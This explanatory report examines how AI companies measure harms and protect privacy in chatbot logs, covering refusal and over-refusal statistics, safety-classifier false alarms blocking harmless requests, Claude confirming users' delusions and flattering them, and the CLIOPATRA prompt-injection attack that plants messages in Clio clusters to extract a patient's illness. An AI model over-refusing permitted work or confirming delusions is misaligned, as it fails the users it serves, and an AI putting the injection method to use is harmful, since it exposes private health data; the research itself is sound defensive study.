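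Those rates come from test prompts, many of them chosen to provoke refusals, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. *RAW* measures how refusals affect users in real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Because a model's replies vary at random, it sometimes refuses one request and answers another that is almost identical. Comparing what users did next in the two cases gives an estimate of the refusal's effect, much as an experiment would. The study covers 15 models. Among the models it could measure precisely, refusals lowered the rate at which users re-engaged by 3 to 17 percentage points for about half, and it found no clear effect for the rest. One model's users appeared more likely to continue after a refusal because persistent users were retrying the request it had refused. The estimates cover all refusals, so they don't isolate the effect of mistaken ones.

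In 2026 the argument over false alarms centred on Claude Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request to this model, Anthropic's software can pass it to a less capable one, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. The press report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a complaint from a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling that this happened at the start of nearly every session, even after typing "Hello". Anthropic didn't immediately respond when asked to quantify refusals, and the reporters couldn't tell whether the false-alarm rate was above or below 5%. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93% to 56% in independent testing that triggered the safeguards.

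Anthropic later retrained its biology classifier on revised rules, and says that it now triggers on many fewer harmless requests. By September 2026, an Anthropic help page listed biology among the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates, so the company must have some measure of false alarms by category. It charges for requests blocked in those categories before any answer appears, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Users would need to know how often harmless requests are blocked, which a ranking of categories doesn't show.

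Better training can't remove all of these errors. In its 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of animal venoms. The stated aim was new painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could have produced paralysing agents. Anthropic argues that a classifier can't reliably detect intent in work like this, so it can't allow all the good uses while blocking the harmful ones. The company's answer is to offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has checked, which requires those users to identify themselves.

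### Watching a launch and an election

Clio was also meant to find dangers that nobody had thought to test for. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. Staff had tested it for foreseeable risks but accepted that they couldn't anticipate everything. After the launch, they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated a computer. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results helped staff refine the safeguards and act against some accounts, but they don't describe any new kind of harm that Clio found.

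In the months before the 2024 US general election, Anthropic's safety staff reviewed clusters of conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led staff to run Clio again, read some individual conversations and, in some cases, remove accounts. The search was for unknown risks, but most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned.

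That is only mildly reassuring. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a pattern is absent, because it could miss harmful behaviour through its own errors or a user's efforts to hide it.

### Signs of mental distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. The last column below converts its percentages to numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users, the approximate total at the time.

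| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The message figure for suicide uses a wider definition, which includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

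OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially. It gives no sample size or margin of error. The main difficulty is that these conversations are rare. Suppose that 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. A company that counted the flags would report a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate. OpenAI compares its system to a medical test for a rare disease, and says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. It doesn't publish how often its detector is right.

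The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Emotional distress exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, and any group of hundreds of millions of users will include many people in crisis. The logs can't show whether someone who wrote about suicide then phoned a helpline or a friend.

OpenAI published the estimates along with evidence that an update to GPT-5 handled these conversations better. The company says that, compared with the August 2025 version, replies that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in conversations about mental health and about suicide, and about 80% less common where users seemed emotionally reliant. These reductions are hard to interpret without a starting rate, because a fall from 20% to 7% and one from 2% to 0.7% are both 65%.

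The company also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time, so even people with clinical training often differ on what a good reply is. Scores from an automated grader that follows one company's guidelines don't show this disagreement.

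OpenAI says it tests its models on deliberately hard cases as well as real traffic because the conversations are so rare. In a later update on the same work, OpenAI adds that some risks become clear only over time, from subtle signals spread across many messages.

### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

Anthropic has looked for disempowerment, a harm that is harder to define. According to *Who's in Charge?*, a conversation disempowers people to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, replaces their values with someone else's, or leads them to act against their own values. Any of these could happen to the veterinary nurse. Claude might wrongly convince her that no other practice would hire her. It might tell her that leaving a sick colleague is selfish, and she might accept this without considering whether she agrees. Or it might write a covering letter that misrepresents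 why she wants the new job, and she might send it unchanged.

Researchers can't see the nurse's values in a log, so they measured the potential for harm. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. Confirming a user's delusion, for instance, counts as severe distortion of reality. Across the study's 1.5 million conversations, Anthropic puts the rate of severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

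The 1-in-1,300 figure represents about 1,140 conversations, so random variation would move it by only about 6% in either direction. The grading is a bigger worry. The researchers report that more than 95% of Claude's grades fell within one level of a human's. This is an easy test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude recognised severe cases, which are the ones the headline figure counts. The first filter also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations that should have been graded.

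The researchers found some errors only when they looked at the clusters. One classifier was supposed to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, for example by calling it "Master". It also picked up users who made Claude call *them* "Master", and this reversal was one of the most common patterns in the results. Anthropic, which has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights", acknowledges that misleading categories are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

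The clusters also gave the researchers some idea of what happened in these exchanges. In severe cases involving beliefs, Claude told users they were right that intelligence agencies were watching them, or that they really were prophets. In those involving actions, it wrote whole sequences of romantic messages for users to send. Users were rarely passive. They asked for verdicts and scripts, usually accepted them, and came back for more. The short phrases in quotation marks in the summaries are illustrations written by a model, not users' exact words.

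A few conversations showed signs that harm had followed. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude. But users can also exaggerate or invent what they report, and the study could not check their accounts.

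User approval is a poor guide to whether a conversation was safe. The researchers also graded more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Approval fell below average where users had apparently acted against their values or taken on someone else's, but it stayed high among those who had adopted false beliefs. In a 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that users' mood usually improved as they talked, and took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. The ratings weaken that inference, because people may also feel better after Claude confirms a delusion.

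In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. The rise came soon after the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, for example, users have fewer to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they were no more common overall.

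Anthropic responds that flattery and excessive agreement have been declining with each Claude model, but that reducing them further won't be enough because users actively hand over their judgement. It wants to teach people to notice when they do this. It also says that its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time and may miss a dependence that builds over weeks, so it suggests studying the problem user by user. That would require linking each person's conversations over time, including those of people in crisis, who have the most to lose if the records leaked.

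## Can private details still leak from summaries of grouped conversations?

An analyst who uses Clio for research never opens a conversation, so the veterinary nurse's private details could reach that analyst only through a cluster's title or description. Anthropic states on its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that extensive testing has confirmed that this output contains no identifiable private information. The testing looked for details that slip through by accident, but other researchers have since shown one way to extract private details on purpose.

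### Anthropic's own test

Tamkin and colleagues looked for leaks in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. The auditor, the model behind Clio's fourth layer of protection, rated the text at each stage from 1 to 5. A résumé full of personal details would get a 1, and a request for a jingle for a named start-up would get a 2. An email inviting relatives to visit Springfield, Ohio, would get a 3, because it narrows the writer down to several thousand people. Anthropic treats scores of 3 and above as acceptable.

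The auditor gave a 1 or a 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and to about 1.5% of Clio's summaries of them. Almost all of the cluster descriptions, which are what analysts see, got a 5. A few got a 4 and none got a 3 or lower, so the fourth layer would have had nothing to delete.

The researchers tested the auditor's reliability on 1,237 cluster descriptions, after adding invented private details, such as names and addresses, to 630 of them. The auditor classified 98% correctly. The examples were deliberately hard, but an auditor that is wrong 2% of the time can't measure a leak rate of 1.5% with much precision.

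The result for cluster descriptions also rests on only about 50 cases, if the 5,000 conversations were grouped into clusters averaging 100 each, as the paper's cost estimate assumes. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. And because the same auditor both filters and tests the output, any kind of private detail it can't detect would pass both the filter and the test. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several layers could fail together in this way.

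### Descriptions that copy what users wrote

Another way to test for leaks is to plant secrets in the data and search the output for them. For *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and put marked secrets, known as canaries, into about 60% of them. The canaries included invented email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses. Software sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each by quoting a few typical messages from it.

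Only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (2.8%) appeared in the published cluster descriptions, so the risk to each invented user was small. But 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries had at least one in their description.

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran software that deletes text shaped like an email address, phone number or postcode. No canaries appeared in the output, but only 32 clusters were left to publish. All 32 included conversations with canaries. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of them had leaked before, so the deletion software must have prevented most of the leaks from these clusters. The canaries were easy to catch, because the search patterns Mehta lists for the software include strings resembling them. The benchmark also counts only exact copies, so a description that mentioned "the only veterinary practice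 on a small island" would not count as a leak.

Clio has a model write new descriptions instead of quoting users, so the 96% leak rate (50 of 52) doesn't apply to it. But its descriptions can still pick up distinctive wording. In August 2026 Anthropic published the cluster descriptions from three studies by outside researchers (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). Before publishing them, it gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which attacks privacy systems to find their weaknesses. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone.

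According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the lab didn't identify any users, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the description repeated phrases unique to that project. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy breach, since many unrelated people use the software and nothing pointed to any of them. It still plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

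### Planting conversations to expose one person

The Imperial team worked from finished output. *CLIOPATRA*, first released in March 2026 by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, describes an attacker who also influences what goes in. (Kairouz, who works at Google, also helped develop the company's Urania system.)

Suppose the attacker knows that a 42-year-old man has chest pains and has asked Claude about them, and wants to find out what illness he has. The attacker writes a message about a 42-year-old man with chest pains, so that Clio will probably group it with the real conversation. The message also instructs the models inside Clio to include medical history in the cluster's description. This technique, called prompt injection, works because language models often can't distinguish the text they should process from the instructions they should follow.

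If Clio's minimum is 50 conversations, the attacker sends 49 copies of a message. Clio deletes the cluster unless the man's conversation joins it and brings the total to 50. The aggregation threshold was supposed to hide him among 49 other people, but the attacker wrote all the other conversations, so the illness named in the cluster's description must be his.

Because Clio counts accounts too, the attacker would need many fake ones, but the spam network shows that this is feasible.

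Annamalai and colleagues couldn't test this on Anthropic's own Clio system, so they rebuilt it from its published description and tried four families of models inside it. They mixed 1,000 public conversations from WildChat with one invented medical conversation, ran the attack, and repeated this for 100 invented patients. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of 47 possible illnesses. A language model that guessed from those facts without seeing Clio's output was right 22% of the time.

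| Models used inside Clio | Summaries that named the illness | Patients grouped with the planted messages | Illnesses the attacker got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 49% | 43% | 39% |
| LLaMA | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Gemma | 39% | 46% | 44% |
| Qwen | 73% | 89% | 81% |

The last column includes lucky guesses, because the attacker guessed whenever Clio's output was no help. With Claude models, if those guesses were right 22% of the time, about 22 of the 39 illnesses came from Clio and 17 from guessing. The attacker can tell which answers came from Clio, since every answer was correct when the researchers had the attacker answer only if a cluster description revealed the illness.

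### What counts as private?

The table's second column describes Clio's first layer of protection before any attack. Claude 3 Haiku named the illness in about half of its summaries, despite instructions to leave out private details. In Anthropic's own test, only about 1.5% of summaries contained anything private.

The two results can both be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic's scale rates a text by how many people it could describe, and an illness mentioned without the person's name could belong to thousands. The auditor's instructions include a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts as an example of a text that should score 5. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic promised much broader privacy protection than removing names.

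This difference also explains the most striking result in *CLIOPATRA*. With five symptoms known, the attacker confidently extracted illnesses from 163 clusters across the four model families. The auditor flagged none of these clusters and gave more than half a score of 5. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that the medical details were generic. Those ratings are defensible by the auditor's own scale. Such a description is dangerous because 49 of the 50 conversations are fake, and only the attacker knows that. Even a better auditor would lack this information if it could read only the description.

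Because a human reviewer might wonder why a cluster's description gives one exact age, the researchers built a second version of the attack that puts a code number in the description instead of the patient's age and gender. With Claude models and five known symptoms, this version got 64% of illnesses right, compared with 63% for the first. Age or gender details still appeared in 18% of the descriptions.

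The researchers also tried the attack on an API key, a secret password that one program uses to access another. An attacker who knew what kind of app the user was building, and for which company, recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. A random 24-character string can't be guessed, so all 56 keys came from Clio's output. But the invented users had asked the chatbot to keep the key exactly as written. Few real users would ask for this, and it may have encouraged the summarising model to copy the key.

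### Would the attack work on Anthropic's system?

The invented patients were easier to find than real ones because each medical message gave an age, a gender, symptoms and an illness. Real people often leave some of these out. The attacker also knew which models Clio was using.

The number of conversations matters more. The researchers repeated the attack on larger samples with Claude models and five known symptoms, which raised the success rate of pure guessing to 50%.

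| Conversations analysed | Illnesses the attacker got right |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 52% |

In a larger sample, the planted messages are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the patient's conversation. At 100,000 conversations, the attacker learned the illnesses of only two patients from Clio. The three studies whose output Anthropic published used about 250,000 conversations each, and the researchers didn't test the attack on a sample that large.

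The experiment also guaranteed that the patient's conversation was in the data. If one in a hundred conversations were sampled at random, the patient's would probably be missing, and the attacker could not change that. The attacker would also have to plant about 4,900 messages to expect 49 in the sample.

Anthropic's appendix includes a threat model, a statement of which attackers the system should withstand and what they are assumed to know. There, Anthropic describes planting conversations as possible but far too difficult for the likely reward, for several reasons besides sampling. Anthropic reveals the dates a study covers only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant the messages or what question the researchers were asking. The messages would also have to form a cluster above the minimum size, then get past automated and human review.

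Sampling and secret dates are serious obstacles for an attacker, but automated review is not, given that the auditor missed all 163 clusters. Human review is harder to judge, because nobody has tested whether a person reading thousands of descriptions would notice a planted one. The Imperial audit doesn't settle this either, because the lab's task was to find violations of Anthropic's threat model, which assumes an outsider who works only from what the company publishes.

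The attacker also has to see the output. While the output stays inside the company, the attack needs a curious employee as well as an outsider. But anyone can read cluster descriptions once Anthropic publishes them, as it did in August 2026.

Because Clio randomly samples from a large number of conversations, the attack is a poor way to learn about a particular Claude user. A small company that ran a copy of Clio on all of its few thousand customer conversations would give its customers much less protection, because it would have fewer conversations and no random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues call Clio-like systems inherently unsafe when they run on 1,000 or 10,000 conversations.

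They also consider how someone might adapt the attack to other companies' studies, though they haven't tried it. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use had fixed categories and published only results that covered at least 100 users. In principle, an attacker could fill a rare category with 99 fake accounts. If a result for that category were then published, the attacker would know that someone else was in it.

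### The average user and the most exposed user

Annamalai and colleagues argue, as many privacy researchers do, that a system should be judged by what happens to its most exposed user. Two patients in 100 is a small number as a measure of the harm a typical report does, and most users' risk is close to zero because nobody is planting messages to expose them. But a low average is little comfort to a woman whose former husband knows her age and symptoms, since he needs to succeed only once and would know that the answer was right.

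An average leak rate is a sensible guide for a company deciding whether a study is worth its risks. But it can't support Anthropic's statement that Clio's output contains no identifiable private information, because that statement is a promise to everyone and would be false if one patient were exposed.

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant, makes a related criticism in *Research highlight*. Cryptographers take a new security protocol seriously only if its designers specify what an attacker can do and show that the protocol withstands it. Tamkin and colleagues considered leftover personal details and harm to groups, but not planted data, even though researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity fails against people who can add their own records.

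Desfontaines accepts that Clio may be safe enough in practice, since Anthropic takes samples, probably controls access well and wasn't sharing the output publicly. But Desfontaines objects that Anthropic's privacy analysis didn't depend on these safeguards. Anthropic presented the design as safe in itself, which implies that others could use it safely with less protection. Anthropic has since published a threat model, which answers part of the criticism. It has also published some of Clio's output, so it can no longer rely on keeping all of it private.

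### True summaries that expose a group

Summaries can cause harm even without an attacker or a mistake, as in the earlier example of a small religious community asking about debt. Suppose 400 people write to Claude in a language with only 3,000 speakers, all from one valley, and Clio correctly describes the cluster as "Get help with gambling debts". A bank that read the description might start rejecting loan applications from anyone in the valley, including people who have never gambled or used a chatbot. Researchers call this a violation of group privacy.

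Clio's protections do little to prevent this kind of leak. The cluster is large enough to pass any likely threshold, and its size makes the claim about the valley more convincing. The auditor would probably give it a 3, which is an acceptable score, because it narrows the writers down to a few thousand people. The scale measures how small a group is, not how damaging the fact might be.

Some findings about groups are harmless. Tamkin and colleagues report that conversations in Japanese and Chinese are more likely than others to discuss elder care, and it is hard to see how this could hurt anyone. Research on how people use AI consists largely of findings like this, so a rule against reporting any finding about a group would prevent most of it.

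Under Anthropic's threat model, a sensitive fact about the members of one recognisable religious congregation counts as a privacy harm, but not the fact that some Claude users are looking for jobs, which could be true of millions of people. The model sets no minimum group size, because the size needed to protect privacy depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster down to 20 real people matters less if they like swimming than if they have asked how to end a relationship.

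Published percentages can also reveal groups too small to publish. In Anthropic's example, 70% of users in a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. Clio withholds the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

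Software can count the conversations in a cluster, but judging whether a fact could be used against the people of one valley requires knowing the valley. Anthropic says group privacy concerns should be addressed when a study is designed and approved. That leaves the decision to the company's staff and the researchers, who may know nothing about the community and can't ask the 400 people who wrote in.

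## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Clio protects people only if its models follow their instructions and nobody finds an attack that its designers missed. Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee, because it sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any published result. The limit holds whatever an attacker knows or plants in the data, but the published results lose detail, mostly about rare cases. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006. The US standards agency, NIST, says that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have used it successfully, and Google has since applied it to chatbot conversations.

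### The definition

Suppose a company runs the same study twice, once with the veterinary nurse's conversation and once without it. If the results differed predictably, someone who knew the other conversations could work out whether hers was included, and perhaps what she wrote. The study must therefore include randomness, so that either run could produce many different results. Differential privacy limits how much the probabilities of those results can differ between the two runs.

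Call the two sets of conversations D and D′, and the study, including its random part, M. Then M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets that differ by one record and every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Adding or removing one conversation can raise a result's probability to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small extra probability δ, where e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) is also called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Delta (δ) allows for a rare failure, and researchers often set it to about one in a million.

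The words "every pair" matter most because they require the limit to hold even for the strangest conversation anyone could write. The limit therefore protects the most exposed user as well as the average one.

To see what a value of ε means, suppose a colleague suspects that the nurse asked a chatbot about leaving her job. Reading the published study can raise the colleague's odds of being right by at most a factor of e^ε. The table ignores δ.

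| ε | e^ε | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 51% | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |

At ε = 14, the mathematical guarantee alone would allow an attacker's mild suspicion to become near certainty. This is an upper limit, and real attackers usually learn much less.

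Differential privacy limits what a study reveals because one person's conversation was in it, but not what it reveals about people in general. If 400 chatbot users in a valley asked about gambling debts, even a small ε would not stop a bank from reading a description of them as a group. The study would produce the same description from the other 399 if one of them had never written.

### Adding up the budget

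Privacy losses accumulate. If a company publishes one study with ε = 1 and another with ε = 2 on the same conversations, the two together have ε = 3, and their δs add up too. This rule is called composition. People speak of a privacy budget because every new question put to the data uses some of it. But losses don't add up across groups that share no conversations. If each conversation belongs to only one cluster, counting keywords in 3,000 clusters uses no more of the budget than counting them in one.

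A second rule, post-processing, makes the method practical. Once a result is differentially private, further analysis can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original conversations again. A company can therefore give noisy counts to a language model and publish whatever the model writes about them without using more of the privacy budget.

### How Urania works

In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google used these rules to build a private counterpart to Clio. Much like Clio, the system first summarises each conversation and embeds the summary. It then finds cluster centres with a private version of k-means, which adds noise and outputs only the centres. It assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but keeps the assignments secret.

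Next, the software counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the count, and drops the cluster if the noisy count is too low. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The software counts how often the model picked each keyword, adds noise to every count, and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Finally, a language model writes a title and a two-sentence description from those keywords alone.

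The keyword list could leak private information if it included a word from only one person's conversation. In one version, software gathers candidate keywords from all the conversations, adds noise to their counts, and keeps only the keywords whose noisy counts are high enough. In another, the list comes from the public WildChat conversations, so it reveals nothing about the private ones.

Each step that uses the conversations consumes part of the privacy budget. In the setting that Liu and colleagues call "high privacy", clustering has an ε of 2, and the cluster sizes, keyword counts and keyword list have 1 each, for a total of 5. Their "very low privacy" setting totals 17.

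### Why the guarantee survives a careless model

Unlike Clio, Urania doesn't instruct its model to leave private details out of the summaries. It instructs the model to note important names and organisations, so the nurse's summary might well mention the island, the practice and its owner.

That summary can affect the published output only by slightly shifting a noisy cluster centre, adding 1 to a noisy cluster size, and adding 1 to at most five noisy keyword counts. The model that writes the title never receives the summary, so it can't copy the owner's name from it. Instructions hidden in a message might make a model choose absurd keywords, but it can still choose only five, and only from the list. Ordinary software has to enforce that limit, because the amount of noise depends on it.

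The same reasoning applies to the attack in which someone plants 49 messages and waits for a patient's conversation to bring the cluster up to 50. In Urania, the patient's conversation still joins the cluster, but it changes each count by at most 1. The attacker knows exactly what the planted messages contributed but can't tell whether the remaining 1 comes from the patient's conversation or from noise.

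### How much noise is enough?

Because one conversation can change five keyword counts, Urania divides the keyword budget by five. The probability that it adds a particular whole number x to a count is proportional to e^(−ε|x|/5). The standard deviation of this noise, a measure of its typical size, is

√(2q) ÷ (1 − q), where q = e^(−ε/5)

This comes to about 1.7 at ε = 4 and about 7 at ε = 1. (Here ε is only the share spent on keyword counts, in settings whose totals are 14 and 5.)

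Suppose that 40 conversations in a cluster led the model to pick the keyword "job applications" and three led it to pick "veterinary medicine". With noise added, the count of 40 will usually fall between 38 and 42 at ε = 4 and between 33 and 47 at ε = 1, so "job applications" is still clearly a common keyword at either setting. But "veterinary medicine" will look no different from a keyword that appeared by chance, because Urania also adds noise to the counts of keywords that nobody used. If nearly all of the 200 keywords have a true count of zero, about 12 of them will show a count of 3 or more at ε = 4, and about 60 will at ε = 1.

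If Urania could reliably report a keyword that came from only a few conversations, the noise wouldn't be hiding one person's contribution.

### What the protection costs

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its descriptions with those from a simplified copy of Clio that has no formal privacy guarantee. They measured topic coverage, the share of topics in the unprotected descriptions that also appeared in the private ones. They also showed a language model individual conversations, each with both descriptions, and asked it to choose the better description.

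| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic coverage | Judge preferred the private description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.72 | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.46 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.27 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.08 | 64% |

Coverage was 0.91 without noise, so writing descriptions from keywords alone loses fairly little. The noise causes most of the loss, especially in the clustering. As the privacy budget shrinks, private k-means finds fewer usable centres and puts some of them where there are no conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the weakest privacy setting to 300 in the strongest.

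The number of clusters fell by 11% between totals of 17 and 14, but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

The judge could prefer descriptions from a system that had lost nine-tenths of the topics because the judge saw only one conversation at a time. Most conversations picked at random are about common subjects, which survive the noise. Comparing two descriptions of a request for computer code gives the judge no way to notice that hundreds of other topics have vanished. With a different way of building the keyword list, the judge's preference for private descriptions reached 70%.

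The judge was also choosing between two poor options, since both kinds of description averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored them separately. It may also favor broad titles. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the unprotected system filed this under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues think human readers might notice such failures more quickly. For a safety team, topic coverage is the more useful measure, because a topic that disappears can't prompt an investigation.

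### Attacks on Urania

Liu and colleagues tried a simple attack. They made up 100 conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical matter, and tested whether a detector could tell from the output if that one had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. Because the attack barely worked even on the simplified Clio, which is unprotected, the lower score against Urania is only weak evidence that Urania is safe.

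*CLIOPATRA* reports a harder test, in which the researchers planted messages in Urania as they had in Clio, and helped the attacker by using the list of possible illnesses as the keyword list. The table shows how often the attacker was right when the output seemed to reveal the patient's illness.

| Models used | Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 65% | 48% |
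| LLaMA | 100% | 58% | 35% |
| Gemma | 100% | 71% | 15% |
| Qwen | 100% | 100% | 51% |

Urania's noise sometimes puts an unrelated illness in the description, so an attacker has much less reason to believe his guess. A woman's former husband, for example, might still guess her illness correctly, but he would be less sure of it.

These budgets are far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. At ε = 25, e^ε is about 72 billion, so the formula rules out almost nothing, and the protection in the table comes from how the noise happened to affect this attack. A cleverer attack might do better. The researchers chose such large values mainly to compare Urania with Clio's auditor, and say that real systems typically don't use values this large. They didn't report results at the budgets of 5 to 17 that Liu and colleagues tested.

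### A total budget of 0.04

In Google's own study of image-making with Gemini, Tucker-Ray and colleagues claim a much stronger guarantee. They used Urania on 2.1 million conversations from early 2026, containing 5.2 million prompts, without looking at any individual prompt or image. They report a total ε of at most 0.04 and a δ of 0, which would mean that one conversation could change the probability of any result by at most about 4%.

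According to the section on privacy accounting, this figure applies to all the statistics in the paper, such as the share of conversations in each country that ask for people in the picture, and it protects a single conversation. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the privacy loss from producing the cluster titles. The titles also came from private clustering, but in Liu and colleagues' design that clustering has its own δ, which is hard to reconcile with a total δ of exactly 0.

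Such a small budget would normally drown many of the results in noise. Random sampling probably explains much of how the researchers managed it. If each conversation has only a small chance q of being in the sample, and nobody knows which ones are, then a study with budget ε on the sample has a smaller budget for the full set of conversations:

ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

With a 2% sample, an ε of 1 becomes about 0.03. Tucker-Ray and colleagues confirm that they sampled this way but don't give the rate, so readers can't tell how much of the protection comes from sampling and how much from noise.

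The study shows that researchers can still report a lot about common patterns under strong privacy. The clusters had titles as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores", a format that many people had evidently copied from social media. Nearly 80% of requests in the social and viral clusters involved people. Noise had a larger effect on comparisons of prompt length and complexity, which the researchers say could not be made precisely. A small ε limits what a study reveals but doesn't make the model's classifications accurate. The researchers couldn't have people check those classifications against the conversations, so they treat the results as showing directions and rough rankings.

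Anyone reading such a figure needs to know which results it covers, what counts as one record, and the value of δ. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's advice on judging claims of this kind. It includes the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could ever be re-identified.

### Two successors

Two Google teams have tried to recover some of the detail that Urania loses. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the loss to private k-means and does not use it. Instead, a language model writes a summary and five keywords for each conversation. Software adds noise to the keyword counts and discards every keyword whose noisy count is below a threshold. A language model proposes topics based on the keywords that remain, then sorts the summaries into those topics. The system repeats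 the process inside each topic to find subtopics.

Calliope's keywords come directly from the conversations, so the threshold must exclude any word that only one person used. Liu and colleagues give a formula for such thresholds. With five keywords per conversation and a δ of one in a million, a keyword's noisy count must exceed 8 at ε = 10, 66 at ε = 1, and 541 at ε = 0.1. Calliope splits its privacy budget across several steps, so its real thresholds would be higher.

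When the privacy budget is very small, few or no keywords pass. The language model then proposes topics from its general knowledge, so the list is coarse but sensible rather than random. Cohen and colleagues tested both systems at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10 on six public collections of text, including bank customers' questions and film reviews. Calliope's descriptions were much easier to match to the right texts, even though Urania had twice the stated budget. The two did about equally well at keeping unrelated texts apart. Calliope is more expensive because a model has to sort every summary at every level. On a collection of over a million short requests, it cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

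*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions that analysts want to answer. Its system identifies the attributes those questions need, such as a conversation's topic and the kind of help requested, and builds categories for each. It then publishes a table of invented conversations whose overall statistics resemble those of the real conversations. Analysts can query the table as often as they like, because further processing of differentially private output doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

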